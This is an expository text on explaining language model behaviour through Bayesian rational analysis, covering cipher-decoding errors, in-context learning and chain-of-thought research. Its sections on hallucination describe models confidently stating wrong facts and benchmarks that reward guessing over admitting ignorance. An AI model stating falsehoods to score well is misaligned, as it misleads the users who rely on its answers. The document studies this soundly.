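Suppose that half of the documents containing "a cup of" are by British writers, who continue with "tea" 90 per cent of the time, and half are by Americans, who do so 50 per cent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) Without other evidence, the best forecast is 0.7. Now suppose that the spelling "colour" appears earlier in 95 per cent of the British documents and 5 per cent of the American ones, and that within each group spelling has nothing to do with drinks. By Bayes' rule, a writer who used "colour" is British with probability 0.95. The best forecast for "tea" is then

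0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88

This is a posterior predictive, the average of the forecasts for the two kinds of writer, weighted by how probable each kind is given the evidence.

Counting documents gives the same answer. Suppose 950 of 1,000 British documents and 50 of 1,000 American documents contain "colour". "Tea" follows in 855 of those 950 British documents and 25 of those 50 American ones, or 880 of the 1,000 documents that contain "colour". In training data with these frequencies, log loss pushes the forecast for "tea" towards 0.88 in documents that contain "colour", even though the program has no explicit reference to nationality.

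Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, prove this for any collection of sources. If someone picks a source at random and then a text from that source, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss satisfies

P(next | text so far) = Σ P(source | text so far) × P(next | source, text so far)

where the sum runs over all the sources. The proof assumes that the true source is one of those in the collection. This holds by construction for texts drawn in the same way as the training data, but it need not hold for whatever a user types in later.

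The formula describes the best forecasts but does not specify how a network produces them. A table of counts would also give 0.88 without representing British or American writers. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to predict behaviour, and do not claim that a language model calculates a prior or any other part of the formula.

Engineers train a network on a finite sample of text. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) notes that the loss on such a sample is lowest for a network that reproduces the frequencies in it, provided the network can represent them. Most long passages occur only once, so this network would be certain of the next word in each of them, as if it had memorised the sample. The posterior predictive, by contrast, is ideal for the wider range of texts from which the sample came. We can't tell from the written objective alone which of the two a network will approach, because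 this also depends on its architecture, the amount of data and how training proceeds.

### Are networks easier to study than people?

Networks are easier to analyze in this way than people are. Psychologists still disagree about the participants' goal in the card selection task, whereas a network's training task is specified in its code. Anderson and Schooler had to use headlines and email to approximate people's environment, but a company that trains a model can keep every document it used. Its researchers can also read and change any weight, which nobody can do with the connections in a living brain.

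Researchers can also repeat the training in a different environment. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips, with a new randomly biased coin for each sequence. Because they had chosen the environment, they could calculate the best possible forecasts exactly and compare the networks' forecasts with them. The digit experiment by R. B. Anderson and colleagues similarly changed the environment for people, but it could do so only briefly, after the participants' earlier lives had already shaped their memories.

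Many of these advantages disappear for the largest models. Ku and colleagues point out that the companies behind many leading systems do not release their training data or weights, so outsiders can study only behaviour. An outsider who estimates word frequencies from public web pages is using a substitute for the environment, as Anderson and Schooler did. Genewein and colleagues add that researchers cannot carefully control the data or compare a model with an exact optimum at that scale, as was possible with their coin flips.

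A second difficulty is that training stops short of the optimum. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for a trained network to match the ideal predictor: some setting of its weights must produce the ideal forecasts, and training must find that setting. Neither is guaranteed. Even a small shortfall can matter, because a model generates text one token at a time and adds each token to its own input. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, a model with a very small excess loss can produce long texts that are far more or less predictable than real ones.

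Many settings of the weights have the same loss. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged, and a layer of 128 units can be ordered in more than 10<sup>215</sup> ways. These orderings all carry out the same procedure. But log loss depends only on the forecasts, so it also can't distinguish between different procedures that give the same forecasts. Anderson had the same problem with behavioural data. Being able to read the weights gives researchers more evidence, but they still have to interpret it.

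### Behaviour without a purpose

All of this assumes that the behaviour is related to the problem. McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) doubt that this is always so in *Letting structure emerge*, a critique of Bayesian models of human thought. They begin with anthills, which can rise 7.5 metres and contain an elaborate network of passages. The ants have no blueprint. They carry grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest, which lets the gases escape, and the architecture is a by-product of this digging.

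McClelland and colleagues' main psychological example is an error that infants make at 8 to 10 months. An experimenter hides a toy several times at one place, A, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at B while the infant watches, and after a short delay the infant reaches for A. The traditional explanation is that infants do not yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. McClelland and colleagues prefer a model of how the body plans a reach, in which the memory of earlier reaches biases the next one towards the same place. This model predicted that infants would sometimes reach back to A even when there was no toy, and that the error would disappear if the infant's posture changed before the last trial. Experiments confirmed both predictions. One could still argue that repeating a successful action is usually sensible, but that argument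 gives no reason to try changing the infant's posture.

Ku and colleagues summarise this position as claiming that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. McClelland and colleagues put it less strongly. They say they give function, algorithm and implementation equal weight, and they object to starting from function because the theorist may be wrong about what the function is. For instance, they doubt that a child learning a language is trying to work out its grammar.

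The worry about choosing the wrong function is weaker for networks because their training task is documented, but the worry about by-products applies directly. A network that must learn new facts quickly, without rehearsing old facts that conflict with them, can lose the old ones. McClelland and colleagues cite this as a discovery made by studying the mechanism. A theorist who knew only that the network should get all the facts right would not have predicted it.

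In some cases, the training distribution explains only part of what a network does. One network they describe learned the names of animals from examples in which dogs were more common than other animals. For a while it called a goat a dog. "Dog" is the best guess for a system that can't yet tell animals apart, so the training distribution explains the choice of name. To explain why the network couldn't yet tell them apart, we have to look at how it learned gradually.

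Ku and colleagues think the levels are useful for language models despite such cases. They argue that the training objective is the one part of these systems we understand well, so it makes sense to reason from it to the parts we don't. An ideal solution is useful even when the network only roughly approximates it, because departures from it show which behaviour needs explaining at another level. They accept that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. McCoy and colleagues likewise do not expect the training task to explain every property of a language model.

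Researchers can also change a network's mechanism while keeping the problem the same, which McClelland and colleagues could not do with infants. If two different architectures trained on the same task and data show the same odd behaviour, the problem is the more likely explanation. If only one shows it, the architecture probably contributes to it. Genewein and colleagues trained both a transformer and a recurrent network on their coin flips, which took little computing power. Few organisations have the data and computing power to do the same with the largest language models.

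## What does training on text prediction explain about a language model's successes and errors?

Language models learn mostly by predicting text, but people use them for other jobs, such as decoding a message or finding out when someone was born. If the training problem explains what a model does, we should be able to predict from that problem which of these jobs the model will get wrong, and how. But networks also learn rare things less well than common ones, whatever their objective, and this simpler explanation predicts many of the same failures. An explanation based on text prediction is therefore useful only where it predicts something more.

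### Why a probable answer should be easier

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. The reader decodes the message by moving each letter back, so how likely the message is should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless predicted that language models would decode likely messages more accurately than unlikely ones.

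Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well the output fits the input, and the second is how probable the output is as text. In a cipher only one output fits, so the first factor is zero for every other candidate and the second should not matter. But a trained network estimates the fit imperfectly and rarely rules out any candidate completely, so common phrases keep an advantage.

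Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coded word stands for "otters". A network gives "otters" a fit of 0.9 and the wrong answer "others" a fit of 0.05. In ordinary text, "otters" is one word in a million and "others" is one in ten thousand. Multiplying fit by frequency gives 0.0000009 for "otters" and 0.000005 for "others", so if there are no other candidates, the wrong word gets about 85 per cent of the probability. If the two words were equally common, the same fits would give the correct word about 95 per cent, even though the network decodes the cipher equally well in both cases. At the original frequencies, the network would have to reduce the fit of "others" to below 0.009 to make "otters" the more probable answer.

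McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones, and that probable inputs would help, but less than probable outputs. A probable input helps only if the task depends on something the model learned from seeing that input, whereas a probable output helps whenever the model is unsure.

### Results for GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven tasks. Most of the tasks have a simple rule that works equally well for every input. Where a task used sentences, they prepared three grades of probability. The probable sentences came from an online news service. For the middle grade, they used another language model to substitute words that were grammatical but unlikely. For the lowest grade, they shuffled the result, leaving the first and last words in place. One sentence appeared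 in these three versions:

- Are they now building a bridge of their own?
- Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?
- Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?

GPT-4 did better in every task when the correct answer was probable. (Pig Latin is a word game in which the first consonants of a word move to the end, followed by "ay".)

| Task | Accuracy, most probable answers | Accuracy, least probable answers |
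|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Numbers showed the same pattern. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time if it was 29. People write "30" more often than "29". Larger numbers also tend to be rarer, so McCoy and colleagues checked whether frequency or size mattered more. For lists of letters, the rank correlation between accuracy and a number's frequency in web text was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for its size. Accuracy was also higher for common numbers than for their immediate neighbours.

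The differences between common and rare tasks were often larger. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in web text, the first because it is the simplest example and the second because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. Lists of numbers served as a control, because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending order and 80 per cent on descending order.

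In the journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) stress that they claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that any of them is impossible. They mostly used plain requests for an answer and expected other ways of asking to raise the scores.

### What rarity explains by itself

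The results for common and rare tasks give little support to an explanation based on text prediction. McCoy and colleagues predicted them from the general observation that networks do better on tasks they have seen more examples of, which is also true of networks that learn to label photographs. Their results for birthdays are similar. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99 per cent of the public figures mentioned most on web pages, and for 23 per cent of those mentioned least. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model has to have seen it, and it will have seen famous people's birthdays more often.

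GPT-4 also did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13. Neither explanation easily accounts for this, because 13 was by far the most common shift in the sample of web text that McCoy and colleagues examined. They suggest that GPT-4's actual training text may have had different proportions, which is possible, but only OpenAI could check.

The effect of answer probability is better evidence, because the argument from Bayes' rule also predicts the direction of the errors. McCoy and colleagues tested this by changing one word in each probable sentence to a similar word that made little sense there, so that "if they don't come" became "if they don't code". If the model favours probable text, its failed attempts at "code" should tend to produce "come", whereas a network that simply learned rare phrases badly could produce anything. Both models restored the likely word more often than they gave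 the correct one. For example, GPT-4 wrote "a very big responsibility" where the correct decoding was "a very beige responsibility".

When GPT-4 could hardly decode the cipher, its answers had little to do with the input. Given messages with a shift of 10, it sometimes produced well-known quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The formula predicts this, since it favors the most probable text when the candidates fit the input about equally well.

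McCoy and colleagues also compared encoding with decoding. With a shift of 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, the two are the same operation, yet GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the probable sentences and encoded 21 per cent. Encoding produces an improbable string of letters, so they conclude that the probability of the output matters more than that of the input. This is weaker evidence than the altered words, because a model trained on little coded text has also had little training in producing it.

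Some errors fit neither account well. GPT-4 wrote "this decryption was engineered by the programming language" instead of "This decision was influenced by the political climate". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", so its overall frequency can't explain the mistake. McCoy and colleagues think that words about ciphers in the instructions influenced the answer. One could instead revise the frequency explanation to say that "decryption" is likely in a text about ciphers, but it would then predict new errors only if one could work out beforehand how each set of instructions changes the probabilities.

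The argument from Bayes' rule also applies outside next-token prediction. A person reading bad handwriting combines the shapes on the page with knowledge of which words are likely. A language model is trained to predict text, much of it from the web, and learns what is likely from that text. This is why counts from web text help to predict which lists GPT-4 will miscount.

### A model trained to reason

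In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with rewards for solving problems. Before answering, o1 writes a hidden chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tasks. On the cipher, o1 was right 47 per cent of the time for the least probable messages and 92 per cent for the most probable. The other three tasks in which they varied the probability of the answer showed the same trend.

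OpenAI reports how many tokens each hidden chain of thought contains, which gives a second measure of difficulty. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

The effect of task frequency was much weaker. At first o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of each task, but many scores were close to perfect, which left little room for a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. In the acronym task, it scored 100 per cent when joining first letters and 99.9 per cent when joining second letters, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

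McCoy and colleagues see both the improvement and the remaining errors as support for explaining a model by its training. In their view, o1 got better at these puzzles because OpenAI had optimised it for reasoning, and it stayed somewhat sensitive to probability because OpenAI had probably also trained it on text prediction. But they had allowed beforehand that the extra training might make o1 less prone to these errors, so they could also have explained the effects disappearing. Their argument also doesn't determine how large the remaining effect should be.

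A literature search found no rerun of these tasks on models released in 2025 or 2026, so the figures may not hold for current systems. The closest recent study is *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), which tested eight models on probability problems. Average accuracy was 0.96 on standard exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. Disguising the usual wording of a problem lowered accuracy by more than 20 per cent. These results resemble the gap between common and rare tasks, but the experiment did not vary how probable the correct answer was as text, so it can't show whether that probability, the most distinctive of the earlier effects, still influences accuracy.

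### Why models state falsehoods

Rarity explains why GPT-4 didn't know the birthdays of obscure people, but not why it gave a date anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report the same behaviour in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation connects producing statements with judging them. Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "accepted" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

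share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × (share of wrong judgements) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof has a case for each kind of wrong judgement. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects, say, 40 per cent of the valid statements in the training text, and δ is zero, then 40 per cent of its own output must also lie below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold each have a probability of no more than 1/|*E*|, so together they make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output, and the rest of the 40 per cent must be errors. For most facts the possible errors far outnumber the truths, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small.

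Suppose a model has no information about a particular birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. Because it rejects the right date along with the wrong ones, half of its judgements are wrong. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, of its statements about this birthday will then be false. The true figure is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7 per cent.

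A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors. This is consistent with the formula, because such a model has a large δ. Its output would look nothing like the training text, in which people state birthdays and rarely say they don't know them. Log loss rewards forecasts that match the true frequencies, and Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, the model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Training on text prediction therefore tends to push δ towards zero and the model away from always answering "I don't know".

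A model that solved the training problem perfectly would match the true distribution of the training text, so it would produce no falsehoods if the text contained none. But learning that distribution would take far too much data. The falsehoods therefore come from the combination of an objective that rewards calibration and a shortage of information.

To estimate the size of the shortage, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If 200 of the 1,000 birds in a notebook belong to species that appear there only once, then the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. In the same way, the share of birthday statements about people who appear only once indicates how often a question will concern someone who never appeared. Calling that share *s*, they prove that for arbitrary facts, with at least 99 per cent probability,

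error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero, an *s* of 20 per cent guarantees an error rate of about 18 per cent. With only one million examples the guarantee drops to about 8 per cent, because the third term is larger.

The idea that networks learn rare things badly would also predict more errors about obscure people, but it would not predict this minimum error rate, or that a model would state a date when it could have declined to answer. Those two predictions depend on the training objective. However, Kalai and colleagues say the objective need not be next-token prediction, because their proof covers any method of fitting a probability distribution to text.

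One can object to how the theory treats truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, has no notion of truth apart from the training documents. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a correct one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that real text contains many errors, which should only raise the model's error rate.

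The proof also covers only base models, which have been trained on text prediction and nothing else. Kalai and colleagues accept that anyone could build a system that never states a falsehood if it used a database and a calculator to answer what it could and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated as a model of text, but that might not matter to users.

### Tests that reward guessing

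Developers train their models further, partly to reduce falsehoods. To explain why falsehoods persist anyway, Kalai and colleagues point to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model's guess at a date has a 10 per cent chance of being right, it earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better choice. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

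They propose that each question should state a confidence level *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should decline.

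This is a rational analysis in Anderson's sense, with the test score as the goal and guessing as the best response. Its weak point is the choice of goal, because a test score affects a model only if developers train for it or use it to choose between models. They plausibly do, but a survey of scoring rules can't show how much this has changed any model's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before its later training and less well calibrated after it. This fits the view that the later training rewarded something other than accurate probabilities, but it doesn't identify test scores as the cause.

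### Why intermediate steps help

Some errors have causes other than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, gets such questions right by first writing out the word letter by letter. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) ask why writing out intermediate steps helps when it gives the model no new information about the world.

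They attribute the benefit to how training text is organised, with each document usually covering a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the two facts may not appear together on either page. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two connections it has often seen instead of one it hasn't.

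In mathematical terms, suppose a model has seen *A* with *B*, and *B* with *C*, but never *A* with *C*. If *A* affects *C* only through *B*, then

P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) × P(*B* | *A*)

where the sum runs over the possible values of *B*. Let each variable be either 0 or 1, and let each match its neighbour 90 per cent of the time. If *A* is 1, the true probability that *C* is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. A model with no information about the pair might say 0.5. Suppose its knowledge of neighbouring variables is also imperfect, so that it expects them to match only 82 per cent of the time. By going through *B*, it would still reach 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.70, which is much closer to the truth.

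Prystawski and colleagues prove that steps help in this way for a chain of variables when training shows only neighbouring pairs. Their proof uses log loss plus a term that pulls every forecast towards equal probabilities. Only the added term applies to a pair that never appears together, so the direct forecast carries no information. The networks in their experiments differed slightly, tending to give the target variable's overall frequency for unseen pairs, and the theory doesn't explain why.

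For the experiments, they generated random networks of 100 linked variables and chose ten in which the links were strong. They then trained a small transformer on a million samples from each. They kept 25 strongly related pairs of variables from ever appearing together, and used those pairs as the test. The training samples came in three kinds:

- **Local.** Each sample contained variables that were close together in the network and therefore influenced one another.
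- **Wrongly local.** The samples contained clusters of variables, but the clusters came from a different network, so the variables in a cluster often had little to do with one another.
- **Full.** Each sample contained nearly all the variables.

Intermediate steps substantially improved the forecasts only after local training. The steps also had to be relevant, because working through randomly chosen variables didn't help. The model could find useful steps by itself. After local training, 70 per cent of its chains included every variable needed to connect the two ends, compared with 34 per cent after wrongly local training. Without steps, a model trained on full samples that included the test pairs needed more than three times as much training to forecast them as well as the locally trained model did with steps.

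These results are hard to explain by rarity alone. The test pairs never appeared together in any of the three conditions, so rarity correctly predicts poor direct answers, but it doesn't explain why steps helped in one condition and not in the others. The objective can't explain the difference either, because Prystawski and colleagues changed the environment and kept the objective and the architecture fixed. This makes their experiment the cleanest test of the three explanations. It is also the furthest from ordinary language models, because the variables took only two values and the model had no training that rewarded correct reasoning.

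Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, study a different kind of locality, within the chain of thought. They argue that a model learns to reason in steps when each token depends only on the few tokens before it, but has to match whole patterns when each token depends on a long stretch of earlier text. They see the two as ends of a spectrum.

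Their argument is about how many examples each kind of learning needs. Suppose a calculation has 20 stages with three possible states at each, and any state can lead to any state at the next stage. There are only 171 steps (nine between each pair of neighbouring stages) but about 3.5 billion complete routes. A model that learns the steps can combine them into routes it has never seen. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the number of random routes needed to cover nearly all the others grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. In experiments with artificial data, transformers learned to reproduce more than 95 per cent of the possible routes in that data after seeing as little as one in a hundred billion of them.

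Larger models also seem to rely mainly on recent text when they reason. Nadgir and colleagues let two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models use only the question and a window of recent tokens less than a tenth as long as the average chain of thought. The models kept at least 90 per cent of their normal accuracy on school mathematics, 80 per cent on competition mathematics and 65 per cent on difficult science questions.

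Short-range dependence can help a model learn but make it easier to disrupt. When Nadgir and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to solve equations, it learned from fewer examples if the training solutions wrote out the current equation after every operation. If the solutions never wrote it out, the model did no better than one trained to answer without any working. But when the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the operations with random ones, the model that wrote out every equation gave 190 correct answers, while the model that never wrote out the equation gave 428.

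In another experiment, they disguised the artificial routes by relabelling the tokens with a fixed scheme that varied across the sequence. Anyone who knew the scheme could undo it, so the sequences contained the same information as before. But the transformers needed more examples, roughly as many as one would expect from the larger number of distinct steps. The notation mattered, as it does with Marr's Roman and Arabic numerals. To predict what a network will learn easily, we therefore need to know both the problem and how the training data represent it.

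## Do trained networks behave like ideal Bayesian predictors?

Ortega, Wang and colleagues proved that when training data come from a mixture of sources, the best predictor works out which sources are likely and averages their forecasts. Their proof does not establish how close a real network gets to this ideal. Small networks get very close when researchers choose the sources and can calculate the best forecasts. Large language models do worse on the few tests available, and researchers disagree about how much the failures matter.

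### Networks trained on many small tasks

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked the proof with recurrent networks trained by meta-training, in which a network works through many short tasks from the same family. The network's weights stay fixed during each task, so it can adapt only through its memory of what has happened so far. Ten of the tasks asked for predictions, for example of the next symbol from a source whose probabilities were new each time. The other four were bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance trying both against using the one that looks better.

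These tasks are simple enough that the ideal strategy is known. For instance, if each machine either pays or doesn't, an agent only needs to remember how often each one has paid and how often it hasn't. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each family of tasks and found that their forecasts and earnings were almost identical to the ideal strategy's. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour. The researchers could also translate between a network's memory and the ideal strategy's running counts, which is evidence about the network's procedure as well as its behaviour.

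Trained networks learn the standard Bayesian strategy when the training objective makes it the best one, but they have no fixed tendency towards it. An agent that maximises its average winnings is indifferent between a bet at known even odds and a bet whose odds are unknown but average out to even. People tend to avoid the unknown odds. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to unknown odds and to risk.

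### Learning from examples in the input

A language model can also adapt with its weights fixed, which is called in-context learning. If its input is "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:", it may continue with "lait", although the input never mentions translation or French. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) with the first Bayesian account of this ability. Xie and colleagues start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject, so a model predicts later passages better if it infers the subject from earlier ones. Given a list of examples, the model uses the same ability to infer what they have in common.

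Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with this kind of long-range coherence. Both transformers and recurrent networks trained on it could learn from examples in their input. But their performance depended on the order of the examples, as it does in large models, whereas an ideal predictor that treated the examples as an unordered set would perform the same in any order.

If a model infers which of its training tasks it is facing, it should do badly on tasks it wasn't trained on. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task had eight hidden numbers. The researchers multiplied eight inputs by these numbers, summed the results and added noise to produce each target. A transformer saw up to 16 examples from one task and predicted the target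 for each new set of inputs.

They varied how many different tasks the training data contained, and compared the transformer with two ideal methods. The first averages all the training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far. The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the hidden numbers to the examples while keeping those numbers small. It is the best method when the hidden numbers can take any values, with probabilities given by a bell curve.

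With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the method that knows the tasks, and it did badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression and became much better at new tasks. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training for longer on the same tasks made the transformer more like the method that knows them below this threshold, and more like ridge regression above it.

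They called the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the transformer did not reach the lowest possible training loss, which a predictor that knew the training tasks would reach. It generalized to new tasks only because it fell short of the optimum for its own training data. But ridge regression is also a Bayesian method, with a prior that covers every possible task, so the finding can equally be described as a change of prior.

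### One urn, two ideal predictors

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) use what they explicitly call a rational analysis to explain why a network ends up with one prior rather than the other. The goal is the training objective and the environment is the training data, as in the study by McCoy and colleagues. The limits are the ways a network's design and training favour some solutions over others.

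They define two predictors for any training set made up of separate tasks:

- The memorizing predictor has a prior that covers only the tasks in the training set.
- The generalizing predictor has a prior that covers the whole distribution from which the researchers drew those tasks.

Suppose the training set consists of two urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and the other with 10 per cent. The researchers chose them by a process in which every proportion of red was equally likely. Someone now draws four balls from an urn with replacement, and three are red.

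For the memorizing predictor, this must be one of the two training urns. The draws have a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 if it is the mostly red urn, and 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 if it is the other. The posterior probability of the mostly red urn is therefore about 0.988, and the forecast that the next ball will be red is

0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

The generalizing predictor allows for every proportion. With this prior, Bayes' rule reduces to adding one imaginary red ball and one imaginary ball of another colour to the count, which gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) ≈ 0.67. A network's forecast could also fall between those of the two predictors. If it weighted the memorizing predictor at 70 per cent and the generalizing predictor at 30 per cent, its forecast would be 0.82.

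The choice of predictor matters most for an urn that was not in the training set. If 60 of 100 draws are red, the generalizing predictor gives a probability of 0.60 that the next draw is red, while the memorizing predictor gives 0.90. This is because the memorizing predictor's prior contains no urn closer to 60% red.

### Why generalization can come before memorization

The memorizing predictor has lower loss on the training urns than the generalizing predictor. If loss alone determined what a network learned, the network should never behave like the generalizing predictor. But earlier researchers had found networks that first generalized to new tasks and then lost that ability with more training on the same data.

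Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorizing predictor needs a record of every training urn, whereas the generalizing predictor needs only a rule for counting. They treat training as if it were a Bayesian choice between the two. After *N* steps of training, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorizing predictor is

log odds = γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup> × Δ*L* − Δ*K*

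and its weight in the network's forecasts is 1/(1 + e<sup>−log odds</sup>).

Δ*L* is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training sequences. A strict Bayesian would give each new example the same weight as the last, so the evidence would grow in proportion to *N*. But a network's loss falls more and more slowly during training, roughly as a power of the number of steps. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore let the evidence grow as *N*<sup>1−α</sup>, where α is between 0 and 1, and the constant γ sets the scale.

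Δ*K* is the penalty for complexity, which comes from a prior that favours simple predictors. A predictor's complexity *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. No method can compute this length in general, so they compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compression programs and used the smallest result. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to 2 to the power −*K*<sup>β</sup>. If β were 1, each extra bit would halve the prior. That penalty turned out to be much too severe, so they estimated β from the data.

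As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, the loss advantage is 0.1 and the complexity penalty is 10. The log odds are then 0.1√*N* − 10. After 2,500 steps they are −5, and the memorizing predictor has a weight of less than 1 per cent. After 10,000 steps they are zero, and the two predictors have equal weight. The memorizing predictor reaches the 70 per cent weight in the urn example after about 11,800 steps, and its weight is above 99 per cent after 22,500.

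Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the crossover:

*N*\* = (Δ*K* / γΔ*L*)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

Adding urns delays the crossover in two ways. The memorizing predictor has more to store, so the penalty rises. Its loss advantage also shrinks, because thousands of known urns cover almost every proportion, so the two predictors give nearly the same forecasts. If the penalty doubled and the advantage halved, the crossover in the example would move from 10,000 steps to 160,000. With enough tasks, the crossover would come after any practical training run had ended, which would explain why the transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues kept their ability to solve new tasks.

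### How well the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers in three settings, with between 4 and 4,096 training tasks. In the first, the network predicted draws from urns with 8, 12 or 16 types of ball. In the second, it performed linear regression. In the third, it saw a series of noisy items labelled 0 or 1, then predicted the label of a noisy copy of one of them. Here, the memorizing predictor uses the item's label from training and ignores the series, while the generalizing predictor uses the labels of similar items in the series.

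They repeated the experiment with different network widths, input lengths and numbers of dimensions, for a total of 72 configurations with 11 training runs each. For each configuration they fitted only α, β and γ, using the transformer's forecasts from 80 per cent of the combinations of task number and training time. They kept the other 20 per cent for testing, and never looked at the weights. The results were:

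| Setting | Measure of fit | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² (share of the variation explained) | 0.97 |
| Classification | Agreement with the transformer | 0.92 |
| Urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

The formula's weights also correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with a separate measure of how close each transformer was to the two predictors. The weights and the measure are not fully independent, because the researchers had already fitted the formula to the same transformers' forecasts.

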